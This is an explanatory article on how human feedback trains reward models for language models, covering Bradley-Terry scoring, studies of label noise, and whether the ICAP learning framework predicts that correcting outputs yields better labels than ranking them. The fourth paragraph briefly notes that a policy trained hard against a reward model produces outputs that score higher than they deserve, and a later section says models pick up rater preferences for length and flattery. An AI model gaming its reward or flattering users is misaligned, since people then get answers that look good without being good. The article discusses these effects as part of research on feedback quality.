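# Correcting or Reviewing Model Outputs as Human Feedback for Reward Models, and What the ICAP Framework Predicts

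## How human feedback trains a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Raters, some paid and some volunteers, compare or score outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from their judgements to score any output, and developers use its scores to train the first model further. The feedback task is what a rater has to do with an output, and the label is the recorded result in the form used for training. The Next Web article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the human feedback platforms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between May 2025 and April 2026, and that they produced around 133 million exchanges.

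Developers use human feedback because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful reply. A program can check a sum, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but most requests have no such test. Another, more practical reason, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Choosing between two answers requires only that judgment, but correcting an answer also requires writing, which gives up some of the advantage.

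A typical reward model is itself a language model with one extra layer on top. It takes a prompt and an output, and the extra layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes three uses for that score. Developers can train on the highest-scoring outputs. They can also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model in training, called the policy, generates an answer, receives a score and shifts towards higher-scoring answers. Or they can leave the policy as it is, generate many answers to each prompt, and show the user the one with the highest score.

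In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. In the notation of Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the book's accompanying course, training maximises E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward model's score, π the policy, π_ref the starting model, KL a measure of how far π is from π_ref, and β the weight of the penalty. Developers use the penalty because the score only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard enough against any reward model will produce outputs that score higher than they should.

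### From comparisons to scores

Most labels record only that a rater preferred one output to another, and a comparison is not yet a score. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each output a hidden strength, which is a positive number, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the two strengths added together. Then write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number at all. The formula becomes:

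P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction the same, so a score of 3.5 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

The reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, with one labelled better than the other. If the rater preferred A to B, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function. The loss is close to zero when the model scores A far above B, and large when it scores B far above A.

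Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 raters in 100 would choose A. If the label favours A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. The update adjusts the model's weights to raise r(A) and lower r(B), in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. With a gap of 3.8, this factor would be only about 0.02, because the model would already predict A with 98% probability. If the rater mistakenly chooses B at the original gap of 0.8, the loss is 1.17 and the factor is 0.69, so the update moves the scores in the wrong direction and is more than twice as strong as the correct label's update. This effect grows as the model becomes more confident in the correct ranking.

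*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions the formula needs to describe real raters. Every output has one true value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks the output that then looks better. The difference between a rater's biases on the two outputs is a new random draw for each comparison, from a logistic distribution centred on zero. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives reason to doubt the first assumption, since it lists preferences that drift during labelling and depend on how someone frames the question. But the last assumption, that raters' biases favour neither output on average, matters more for the choice of feedback task.

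Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models have little evidence about each output. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, 130 models were compared 1.7 million times, so each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, an output normally appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to pool evidence across similar outputs. This allows it to score text that no rater has seen, but it also means that a mistake about one output affects the scores of others like it.

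### What raters produce

Developers can ask raters for other kinds of feedback besides a choice between two outputs. The table lists the tasks by how much the rater produces, from least to most.

| Feedback task | What the rater produces | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | A thumbs up or down on one output | Common inside chatbot products |
| Rate | A score for one output, say from 1 to 5 | Common, often as a supplement to ranking |
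| Rank | An order, usually a choice between two outputs | The standard task |
| Mark | The wrong words or passages, pointed out but not replaced | Little used |
| Correct | The same output, changed until it is acceptable | Known mainly from research |
| Complete | A missing part of an output | Little documented |
| Write from scratch | A whole answer to a prompt | Once central, now mostly for specialist fields |

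Ranking is so dominant that people often treat RLHF as another name for learning from pairwise preferences, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Raters frequently also say how strongly they prefer an output, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these answers to better or worse. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at scale.

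Soon after ChatGPT appeared, around 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a leading model. Since then, according to Lambert, strong models have become the main source of example answers, though people are still needed in fields such as health care and law.

The public record is poorest for the middle of the table. Lambert puts token-level labels and written feedback among the alternatives that developers have pursued in less detail. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) counts corrections among six basic kinds of feedback, but it describes research rather than industry practice. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes its paid workers' tasks as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". This list omits correction, but it is only one sentence long, and companies publish very little about how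 they collect this data. Some may well be buying corrections without disclosing it, and they could turn these into preference pairs with the repaired text as the better output.

Less demanding rating tasks do not necessarily give noisier labels. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for video, cites agreement of about 89 per cent for checklists of yes-or-no questions, and warns of severe ambiguity when raters have to choose between two clips of similar quality. However, checklists yield coarser scores.

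### Random mistakes and shared errors

Raters make two kinds of mistakes, and whether buying more labels helps depends on the kind. A random mistake is one that a single rater makes on one occasion, for example by misreading a line or clicking the wrong option when tired. A shared error is one that most raters make on the same item because something about the item misleads them.

Adding raters makes the majority label more accurate only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each rater independently picks the worse output 20 per cent of the time. The majority of three raters is then wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority of five 6 per cent, and the majority of eleven about 1 per cent. But suppose 60 per cent of raters pick the worse output on some item because it is longer and sounds more confident. Adding raters then increases the error rate, to 65 per cent for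 the majority of three and 75 per cent for the majority of eleven.

Raters usually label many different pairs once each. Across those pairs, random errors in favour of long answers cancel random errors in favour of short ones. But if raters generally prefer long answers, their biases don't average to zero, and the reward model learns to treat length as part of an answer's value.

Evidence of random variation in human labels is easy to find. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two screened experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of items in the MultiPref collection of 10,461 comparisons, although some of that disagreement may reflect differences of taste, or of degree on the five-point scale. Voting removes part of the random variation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from language models with those of three human coders and found that the models generally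 agreed better with the coders' majority than with individual coders.

Errors that raters share are harder to detect because the raters don't disagree. Lambert lists several that pass from raters into models, namely preferences for long answers, certain formatting, strong openings, and flattery of the user. *Averaging Bias* (2026) documents a less obvious one. A single invented sentence makes a summary unfaithful to its source, however good the other sentences are. Yet on two of four benchmarks, raters' overall verdicts matched the average sentence score more closely than the lowest one. This was true for each of the five AI judges used to score the sentences.

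The best estimate of how much shared errors weaken a panel of judges comes from AI judges rather than human ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the mistakes of nine models overlapped so heavily that the panel was worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of good labels. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking annotations, accounts for this by allowing for both a correct label and a common bias as explanations whenever judges agree.

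### Training on wrong labels

Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels directly, using simulated raters instead of people. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true ones. A simulated rater picked the better output with probability σ(β·Δr), where Δr is the gap between the two outputs' true scores and β now stands for the rater's skill. The raters therefore made most of their mistakes on close pairs, as people probably do. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5 to 38 per cent, with 40,000 labels each time. A reward model trained on each set of labels then chose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the original reward model was used to score the chosen answer.

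Performance fell as label errors rose, by an amount that depended on the training method. Bradley-Terry reward models did best when fewer than about 10 per cent of labels were wrong. Above that rate, performance fell less for simple classifiers, which predict whether an output won its comparison without using the other output. When Sun and colleagues held skill at β = 1 and increased the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000, the classifiers also improved more steadily.

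Real raters probably make errors more than that 10 per cent of the time. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25 per cent. If there is a right answer and two raters err independently, each would have to be wrong about 15 per cent of the time to disagree that often. Any errors they share would add to that rate, because they don't show up as disagreement.

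Reward model training seems to work despite random label errors if there is enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a run in which 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels were randomly reversed. The scaling trend was the same as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser, and more comparisons were probably needed for the noise to average out.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in a public set of 160,800 preference pairs and trained two reward models on the result. Swapping 16 per cent of the labels was enough to halve the average gap between the smaller model's scores for better and worse outputs, and 33 per cent was enough for the larger model. Developers would have had trouble noticing this from accuracy on test pairs, which dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels wrong.

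Which labels were wrong mattered even more. Swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the widest score gap left the signal largely intact, while swapping them on the 30 per cent with the narrowest gap nearly destroyed it. Every label in the narrow-gap group was wrong, so the test looks more like a shared error on hard items than scattered mistakes. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) similarly found that consistent bias in simulated ratings, especially a compressed scale, did more damage than random scatter. All of these errors were artificial, and none of the experiments changed the feedback task.

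A developer with money to spend on labels can buy more of the same kind, which reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of errors that raters share. Showing raters outputs that differ more in quality also helps. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels exactly as much as doubling the raters' skill. The developer can also ask raters to do more with each output by finding the error, repairing it, or supplying what is missing. ICAP, a framework from educational psychology, holds that people learn more as their activity moves from passive to active to constructive to interactive. That is a claim about how much people learn, and it may not apply to the quality of the labels they produce.

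Another result from Wu is less encouraging. Fifty raters each chose the better of two answers in twenty trials, and in half of the trials they also had to write out their reasons. In four of those, the page showed them the answer they had just rejected and presented it as their choice. They failed to object 91 per cent of the time, and some wrote reasons in favour of the answer they had rejected. Explaining a choice takes more work than clicking on it, but here the extra work did little to expose wrong labels. This leaves open whether another kind of extra work, such as correcting the output, produces better labels, and whether the improvement is large enough to make up for rating fewer items.

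## The ICAP framework and the evidence for it

ICAP was developed to help teachers choose between learning activities. Educators widely agree that students should learn actively, but a teacher can't tell from that advice whether underlining a text is as good as summarising it, or whether a discussion would be better than either. *The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) sorts students' visible behaviour into four modes of engagement, which it ranks from most to least effective for learning: interactive, constructive, active and passive. Researchers have mostly tested this ranking by measuring what students knew afterwards, and seldom by measuring the quality of their output.

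### The four modes

Students are passive when they take in material and do nothing else that an observer could see, such as reading silently or listening to a lecture. They are active when they handle the material in a way that focuses attention on part of it, for example by underlining a sentence, rewinding a video or copying out a step of a solution. Choosing an answer from a menu or answering yes or no also counts only as active, because neither adds anything to the material. Reading a whole passage aloud takes more physical effort than underlining one sentence, but Chi and Wylie place it closer to passive because the reader doesn't focus on any particular part.

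Constructive students produce something that goes beyond what they received, which can be checked by comparing their output with the source material. A student who draws a diagram for a worked physics problem that lacks one is constructive, while a student who copies a diagram that came with the problem is active. An explanation likewise counts as constructive only if it contains more than the original text. In *Translating the ICAP Theory of Cognitive Engagement Into Practice*, Chi, Adams and colleagues (2018) write that their definition ignores how correct, detailed or complete the output is. A student may learn from working out a wrong explanation, but a rater's wrong correction adds a wrong label to the reward model's training data.

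Interactive work needs two partners who are both mostly constructive and who take turns often enough to build on what the other has said. Two students who copy each other's homework are only active. When one partner explains and the other just agrees, the speaker is constructive and the listener is only active. Chi and Wylie also accept a teacher, a parent or a computer program as a partner, provided the replies respond to the content.

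### Why a higher mode should teach more

Chi and Wylie pair each mode with a mental process and with the kind of knowledge they expect it to leave behind.

| Mode | Example while reading a text | Assumed process | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Reading silently | Storing | Can recall the material in the same context |
| Active | Underlining | Integrating | Can apply it to similar problems |
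| Constructive | Explaining the text to oneself | Inferring | Can transfer it to unfamiliar problems |
| Interactive | Asking and answering questions with a partner | Co-inferring | Can produce ideas that neither partner had |

Storing means keeping new information without connecting it to anything. Chi and Wylie illustrate this with a student who learned a passage about how blood clots without changing her old belief. When asked how a cut heals, she correctly described platelets forming a scab, but when asked for her own theory, she said that the cut vessel dies and that the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals.

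In integrating, new information activates relevant prior knowledge and fills gaps in it. In inferring, the student goes further and derives something the material didn't state. Chi and Wylie also count revising and repairing as inferring, by which they mean that the student changes something they had learned wrongly. Fixing an error in someone else's text may or may not lead the student to repair their own knowledge in this way. Co-inferring is inferring in turns. For example, Alice draws a conclusion, Bob combines it with what he knows and draws another, and Alice can then build on both.

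The ICAP hypothesis is that students learn most from interactive activities, followed by constructive, active and then passive ones. The reason is that each higher mode keeps the processes of the lower ones and adds another. A student who draws a diagram, for example, has to handle the material, and handling it requires paying attention to it. Chi and colleagues later suggested that the widest gap should lie between active and constructive, since only constructive and interactive activities involve inferring. The hypothesis doesn't predict which of two activities in the same mode teaches more, such as asking questions or inventing a method.

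This derivation is theoretical. Chi and Wylie call the mental processes hypothetical and say they have run no studies to verify that each mode triggers the process they assign to it. The ordering would still hold if some details were wrong, because it mainly requires that the processes differ between modes. But higher test scores among constructive students don't show that inferring was the reason.

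### What students do with a constructive assignment

A teacher can assign a constructive task and get active work back. Chi and Wylie give the example of a student who is asked to write a summary and does it by deleting the unimportant sentences and copying the rest. They therefore distinguish the intended mode from the enacted one, and recommend looking at what the student wrote before deciding which mode the student used. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to thought, since someone who appears only to be underlining may be thinking hard about the argument. Chi and Wylie accept this, and claim only that visible behaviour makes a certain kind of thinking more likely.

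The gap between intention and enactment was large. In a five-year project, Chi and colleagues taught schoolteachers about ICAP through an online module, and 13 of them then designed and taught lessons meant for particular modes. The researchers collected 1,171 pieces of students' written work from 31 classes and divided them into 18,131 segments. Only 17 per cent of segments from lessons intended as constructive contained anything beyond the lesson material, compared with 14 per cent from lessons intended as interactive and 2 per cent from those intended as active.

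The teachers were partly to blame, since only 53 per cent of the written instructions in their constructive lessons asked students to generate anything. But even for individual worksheet questions that required an inference, Chi and colleagues found one in only 42 per cent of the response segments, compared with 5 per cent for questions that students could answer from the material. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted an answer identical to the teacher's as active when they couldn't tell whether the student had written it before or after the teacher gave it.

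Students still learned significantly more in the constructive lessons than in the active ones. This gives ICAP some support, but most of what students wrote was active in both kinds of lesson, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the small amount of constructive work. The worksheet result is more useful for a feedback task. Explicitly asking for something new increased constructive work about eightfold, but more than half of the requests still failed to produce it.

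### Experiments comparing the modes

The only experiment in Chi and Wylie's review that compares all four modes came from Chi's own laboratory. Menekse, Stump, Krause and Chi (2013) had undergraduates read a short background passage on materials science and then split them into four groups. The passive group read a further text, and the active group read the same text and highlighted the important sentences. The constructive group interpreted a graph of the text's information without seeing the text, and the interactive group interpreted the same graph in pairs. Chi and Wylie report that learning improved by around 8 to 10 per cent with each step from passive to interactive.

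The pattern is clean, but the step from active to constructive changed the material as well as the activity, so part of the gain may have come from seeing a graph instead of prose. *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework* (Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2023), which gives the sample as 120 students, raises a different objection. The passive group had to read aloud, which stopped them from rereading difficult passages as an ordinary reader would. If this reduced how much they learned, the results make passive learning look worse than they should.

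Menekse and colleagues also ran a study with 42 engineering undergraduates during a course, using one mode each day. The constructive and interactive modes barely differed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Thurn and colleagues point out that each day also covered different content and ended with a different test, so a mode could have looked more effective because its topic was easy. The study had no passive condition. Of the two studies, one supports the step from constructive to interactive, and the other found a difference near zero.

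The rest of the evidence in the review comes from other researchers' studies, most of which weren't designed with ICAP in mind. Chi and Wylie sorted the conditions in these studies into modes afterwards. Two of the studies cover three modes each. In a study of evolutionary biology, students who explained the material did better on later tests than those who summarised it, who did better than those who listened. In a study of plate tectonics, students who drew diagrams from a text did better than those who wrote summaries of it, who did better than those who only read it.

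Most of the review consists of pairwise comparisons, and a few resemble the choice designers of feedback tasks make between asking people to select and asking them to produce. Students who typed notes freely learned more than students who cut and pasted from the text. Highlighting and pasting, both "active" in ICAP's terms, led to the same amount of learning. Students who wrote their own labels for the links in a concept map made more accurate and more complex maps than those who picked labels from a list. This last result is about the quality of what students produced, so it is more relevant than most to the quality of feedback labels.

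In another comparison, students who took notes together on a shared system wrote better notes than students who worked alone, with more reflections and questions, but the researchers found no significant difference in what the two groups learned. Chi and Wylie attribute this to the small sample, which is plausible. Even so, the result supports shared note-taking as a way to get better notes, but not as a way to help students learn more.

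Chi and Wylie acknowledge that most of the studies they found compare constructive activities with passive ones, and that far fewer compare constructive activities with active ones. The second comparison matters most for choosing a feedback task, because a rater who reads two answers and clicks on the better one is already doing more than reading.

Chi and Wylie also had a good deal of freedom in how they sorted activities. They classify a whole-class discussion as passive because most students are only listening. Solving an algebra problem is active if the student plugs numbers into a formula and constructive if the student has to rethink the problem. They explain why two groups of note-takers did equally well by assuming that both groups copied their notes, though they admit that one would have to see the notes to be sure. Each of these decisions is reasonable, but Chi and Wylie made them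 knowing how the studies had come out and while looking for studies that supported the hypothesis.

### Correcting and completing flawed material

Chi and Wylie count correcting a concept map as constructive, because the student has to revise it. A concept map is a diagram in which labelled arrows connect ideas, such as an arrow labelled "prey upon" from "wolves" to "deer". In *The effect of concept mapping to enhance text comprehension and summarization*, Chang, Sung and Chen (2002) tested three ways of using these maps with 126 fifth graders: correcting a map, working with support that gradually faded, and generating a map themselves. Correcting a map improved the children's text comprehension and summaries, and fading support improved their summaries. The published summary of the results lists no gain from generating a map.

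ICAP doesn't predict this difference, since all three methods ask children to be constructive. Chang and colleagues began their study concerned that concept mapping can overload students, which may explain the result. A child who starts from an empty page has to choose, arrange and connect the ideas all at once, while a child with a flawed map can spend the same effort on the parts that look wrong. So producing more doesn't always mean learning more, and correction may be a better exercise than writing from scratch. One important difference from rating a model's outputs is that a child correcting a map knows it contains mistakes, while a rater often doesn't know whether there is anything to fix.

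Some evidence also supports filling gaps. In an earlier study by the same team, *Learning through computer-based concept mapping with scaffolding aid*, some students built a map by themselves and others received an incomplete map with blanks for some of the ideas and links. Both groups got hints and feedback from the computer. According to a later summary of the work, students learned more efficiently with the incomplete map. Chi and Wylie cite similar findings that students who supplied missing steps in worked examples could apply the method to new problems better than students who studied complete solutions. In one version, the researchers removed more steps as students became more proficient, which suggests that the right amount to leave out depends on what the person already knows.

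### Where the ordering should fail

Chi and Wylie name several conditions under which they would not expect higher modes to outperform lower ones, including when the test is easy. In the laboratory study by Menekse and colleagues, all four groups did equally well on simple multiple-choice questions and differed only on harder ones. In another experiment, geometry students who explained their solutions did no better on easy-to-guess items, but did better on hard-to-guess items and unfamiliar problems.

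This exception is easy to trigger by accident. Teachers in the 2018 project wrote 69 test questions that they thought required an inference, but 75 per cent of them tested only memory because the teacher had given away the answer during the lesson. As a result, more than half of the tests had no question that could reveal deeper learning. The same limit would apply to raters. If one of two outputs is obviously better, a rater who thinks hard about them will pick the same one as a rater who only glances at them.

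Arbitrary rules are another exception. Wylie ran an experiment in which students learned when to use "a", "an", "the" or no article in English. Some chose the correct article, and others chose both the article and the rule that justified it. The second group learned no more than the first. Chi and Wylie suggest that explaining doesn't help when the rules are conventions with exceptions and have no deeper reason behind them. They also suggest that choosing a rule from a list may be just as active as choosing an article, in which case ICAP would have predicted no difference. The same result can therefore count as a confirmation or an exception depending on how one classifies the task, which is a weakness of the framework.

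The third exception concerns people who lack the concepts they need. When they put more effort into working with the wrong concepts, they reach a more elaborate wrong answer or no answer. Chi and Wylie's example is emergence, where a large-scale pattern arises from the behaviour of many small parts. Students are used to thinking of one event causing the next, and have nothing to build a different explanation from. Answering constructive questions helped them learn what individual molecules do, but not how the molecules' behaviour produces the visible pattern.

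Tasks within one mode can also differ a great deal. Chi and other colleagues asked pairs of sixth graders to study objects launched at different speeds and heights. Some pairs invented a method for predicting where an object would land, and others compared and contrasted the cases. Both tasks are interactive, but the pairs who invented a method learned more because they related the features of the problem to each other. On their worksheets, all of the inventing pairs wrote statements that connected three features, such as speed, height and distance, while only 10 per cent of the comparing pairs did. The other comparing pairs tended to note one feature at a time. The wording of the task determined what the students paid attention to, even though both tasks nominally involved the same amount of generating and discussing.

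### The critique by Thurn and colleagues

Thurn and colleagues reject two of the framework's central assumptions and think teachers shouldn't rely on it. The first assumption is that visible behaviour shows how students are thinking. A student watching a video looks passive, but if the teacher has told the class to watch for a particular event, she may be relating that event to everything she knows about the subject. A student copying an example from the board looks active but may not be thinking about it at all. Thurn and colleagues recommend that teachers instead use frequent short assessments to find out what students have understood.

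Chi had already conceded much of this in earlier texts. Chi and colleagues (2018) "totally agree" that behaviour alone is a poor indicator, and propose also looking at what the student produces. They describe the match between behaviour and thinking as imperfect but good enough for a whole class, or for one student over time. Thurn and colleagues reply that researchers who apply ICAP tend to forget this caveat and go by behaviour alone. They also find it unclear when a teacher should check what the student produces. Chi and Wylie had called this check necessary, but a 2021 article by Chi, quoted by Thurn and colleagues, reserves it for "rare occasions".

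The critics are more convincing on this point, and Chi's own data support them. In the constructive lessons of the 2018 project, 82 per cent of the written segments were active rather than constructive. When a check finds mismatches that often, it has to be routine. The problem is less serious for tasks that leave a detailed product, which can be examined for signs of thought, than for tasks that leave only a single click, which provides no such evidence.

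Thurn and colleagues also criticize the ranking itself. They know of no systematic evaluation of it, and they argue that no mode is best in general because the right one depends on the learner, the goal and the moment. They cite a series of studies in which sixth graders learned algebra better from direct instruction than from carefully designed materials for independent study, even though the direct instruction seems to have involved more passive and less constructive work. They connect this result with the well-established finding that beginners benefit from close guidance.

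Chi and Wylie also answer this objection. ICAP describes what learners do, not what the teacher does, and a guided lesson can include many constructive moments. A tutor who says "and it goes from the atrium to the...?" and waits is guiding the student and also asking them to generate something. On this view, the algebra studies compare two ways of teaching, and we can't tell which mode of engagement worked better without knowing how the students responded. The defence is fair, but it makes the framework harder to test. If a lesson that looks passive produces good results, a supporter can always say that the students were being constructive in ways no one observed.

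This defence does not refute the point about beginners, which agrees with Chi and Wylie's own exception for people who lack the necessary concepts. Neither side gives a rule for how much knowledge is enough. Such a rule would be useful for feedback tasks, because the outputs that need the most careful thought are often ones that raters are barely competent to judge.

### Perceived and measured learning

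Two large studies from 2024 reach different conclusions about the ranking. Wekerle, Daumiller and colleagues (2024), in *Putting ICAP to the test*, followed ordinary teaching at a German university. After each of 170 course sessions, the teacher listed what students had done and for how long, and coders sorted the activities into modes. Students gave 3,820 assessments of the sessions, using a scale from 1 to 8 for statements such as "I have learned a lot in today's session". Wekerle and colleagues then tested whether the share of session time spent on digital activities in each mode predicted the ratings.

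Only interactive time significantly predicted learning, with a standardised coefficient of 0.11. The coefficients for passive, active and constructive time were 0.05, −0.04 and −0.01, none distinguishable from zero. However, no two modes differed significantly from each other in their relation to learning, and Wekerle and colleagues conclude that their data don't support the superiority of the higher modes. Students also reported less joy in sessions with more passive time.

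The result is weaker evidence against ICAP than it seems. In an average session of 80 minutes, students spent 41.5 minutes on passive digital activities and only 3.3 minutes on constructive ones, so there was little constructive activity to measure. The coefficient for constructive time has a standard error of 0.09, so a true effect as large as the one for interactive time would fit the data. Teachers may also have reported what they had planned rather than what happened, a risk that Wekerle and colleagues discuss. Most importantly, students reported at the end of class how much they thought they had learned, whereas ICAP predicts differences in depth of understanding, which Chi and Wylie expect to appear only on demanding tests.

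In *Learning activities in technology-enhanced learning*, Sailer, Maier and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, on university teaching with and without digital technology. They used only objective outcomes such as exam scores, not self-assessments. They classified both sides of every comparison by ICAP mode to see whether technology helped more when it moved students to a higher mode. The table gives the effects they pooled from 16 of the meta-analyses, in standard deviations of the learning outcome.

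| What changed when teachers used the technology | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Same mode, no added support | 0.01 |
| Same mode, with added support such as feedback or hints | 0.46 |
| From passive to active, or from constructive to interactive | 0.15 |
| From passive or active to constructive or interactive | 0.85 |

An effect of 0.85 is large by the usual standards in education, and it is for the comparison where Chi and colleagues had expected the widest gap. There is much less evidence for the smaller steps. The 0.15 estimate combines only three results, and by far the most precise comes from studies of lectures in which students answered multiple-choice questions with clickers. The one result for moving from constructive to interactive was large, at 1.20, but it covered only peer feedback on writing in language classes.

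Sailer and colleagues can't say how much of the 0.85 comes from the change of mode. Simulations and tutoring programs usually add feedback and hints as well as more demanding work, and the second row of the table shows that such support helps even when the mode stays the same. They also had to classify lessons from brief descriptions, and treated ordinary classroom teaching as active unless they knew otherwise. Individual results vary widely. In training for advanced life support, realistic simulations improved factual knowledge by 0.71 standard deviations but left the ability to apply it unchanged, the reverse of what ICAP would predict.

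Sailer and colleagues' study deserves more weight than the other on the question of learning, because it rests on controlled comparisons and tests. It supports a simpler claim than the four-step ranking, that people tend to learn more when they have to generate something than when they only receive or select. Smaller studies in more natural settings give this claim some support. Wekerle and colleagues cite an online course in which constructive and interactive forum posts were associated with greater knowledge gains than active ones. They also cite work in which students did better when they saw a worked example before attempting a problem than when they attempted the problem first, particularly if they knew little to begin with. A passive step can therefore make the constructive step after it more productive, which a ranking of single activities cannot capture.

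## What ICAP predicts for feedback tasks

Suppose someone asks a model how cooking pasta in the mountains differs from cooking it at sea level. The model answers that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains because the air is colder, so pasta cooks faster. Water does boil at a lower temperature there, but this is because the air pressure is lower, and the cooler water cooks pasta more slowly. The table shows what a rater would do with this answer and its two errors in each feedback task, and the engagement mode each task belongs to.

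| Feedback task | What the rater does with the pasta answer | Engagement mode |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Clicks thumbs down | Active |
| Rate | Picks 2 out of 5 | Active |
| Rank | Clicks on another answer that gives the right cause | Active |
| Mark | Highlights "colder" and "faster" | Active |
| Rank with written reasons | Picks the other answer and explains what air pressure does to boiling | Constructive |
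| Correct | Rewrites the cause and changes "faster" to "more slowly" | Constructive |
| Complete | Gets the sentence up to "because" and supplies the rest | Constructive |
| Discuss | Works out the cause with another rater, each adding to what the other said | Interactive |

Most of these classifications follow Chi and Wylie's examples for students, in which selecting and highlighting are active, while correcting, filling in missing steps and justifying a step are constructive. No feedback task is passive, because each one requires a response.

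People who recommend "active correction" usually mean that a rater should repair an answer instead of just approving it. The term can cause confusion because ICAP classifies repairing an answer as constructive, while approving one already counts as active.

### What raters do with the task

The table lists the modes a developer would intend, but a rater can do any of the constructive tasks in a way that is only active. Deleting the words about colder air removes an error without supplying the cause, much as a student can write a summary by deleting sentences. Pasting in a line from a website is also active, because the rater is only copying. Changing "faster" to "more slowly" is harder to classify, since the rater may have reasoned from the boiling point to the cooking time or may just have had a hunch. Chi and Wylie would look at what the rater wrote, but two words show little about how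 the rater chose them.

People also correct less than one might expect. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers told writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. Edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers changed their planned analysis to record whether a writer had edited the text at all, instead of how much. Many writers may have agreed with the paragraph, but a developer who pays for corrections could still get back many unchanged outputs, which are in effect approvals.

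Written reasons have the same weakness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset for which raters had to justify 28 per cent of their choices in their own words. The team removed raters who kept giving poor reasons, pasted in their reasons, or seemed to have used AI to write them. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks.

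A rater can also think harder than the task requires. Suppose someone reads two answers about pasta, notices that they give different causes and works out which is right. Chi and Wylie call this inferring, and they list comparing and contrasting among constructive activities. The developer sees only a click, the same as from someone who preferred the shorter answer. If many raters already compare answers this carefully, asking them to write will add less than ICAP suggests.

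Chi and Wylie still expect some benefit from putting thoughts into words. Writing reduces how much people have to hold in memory, gives them something to check for mistakes, and shows them whether they know the material. They also believe it commits people to what they have written and gives them a sense of ownership. That may be good for a student, but a rater who has just written a wrong explanation may become less willing to drop it.

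### From learning to labels

ICAP predicts what people will know after an activity. A label records a judgement about one item, usually made while the item is still on the screen, so it doesn't test learning.

Work can improve without lasting learning. *Working in Pairs* (2018) reports experiments with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. On all three types of task studied, those who talked with a peer did significantly better than those who worked alone. But when they later worked alone on the same type of task, they did no better than the others. Learning can also come too late to improve the labels. If a rater discovers the role of air pressure only on the tenth answer, the first nine labels are still wrong.

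The step from "people learn more" to "labels are better" requires four assumptions: the task helps the rater better understand the specific item being rated, better understanding leads to a more accurate judgement, the label reflects that judgement, and the gain is worth the time.

Correcting an answer plausibly helps a rater understand it. A thumbs down requires noticing only one error, while replacing the stated cause means asking what the real cause is. However, the text on the screen also directs the rater's attention. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelled video segments with a model's suggestions in front of them. They moved the boundaries in about 65 per cent of cases but never deleted a suggestion outright. The paper points out that people can edit actively and still keep to the structure the model proposed. This is a form of anchoring,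 and the pasta answer could anchor a rater in the same way. A rater might fix the cooking time and never question the claim about colder air, because it sounds like background.

A rater who understands an answer perfectly still has to decide how much its faults matter. Knowing about air pressure doesn't settle whether a correct but rambling answer is better than a short one with a small mistake. Spending longer on an item doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) created outputs of known quality and had people either compare them or score them against expert-written criteria. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median scoring 4.73 minutes, yet the comparisons recovered the quality differences better. Raters picked the higher-quality output 66.9 per cent of the time.

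About two-thirds of the raters' advantage over chance was associated with length, so they may have been rewarding longer outputs as much as better ones. Both tasks are active in ICAP's terms, so the study doesn't test the ranking of modes. It does count against the more general idea that more work per item leads to better judgement.

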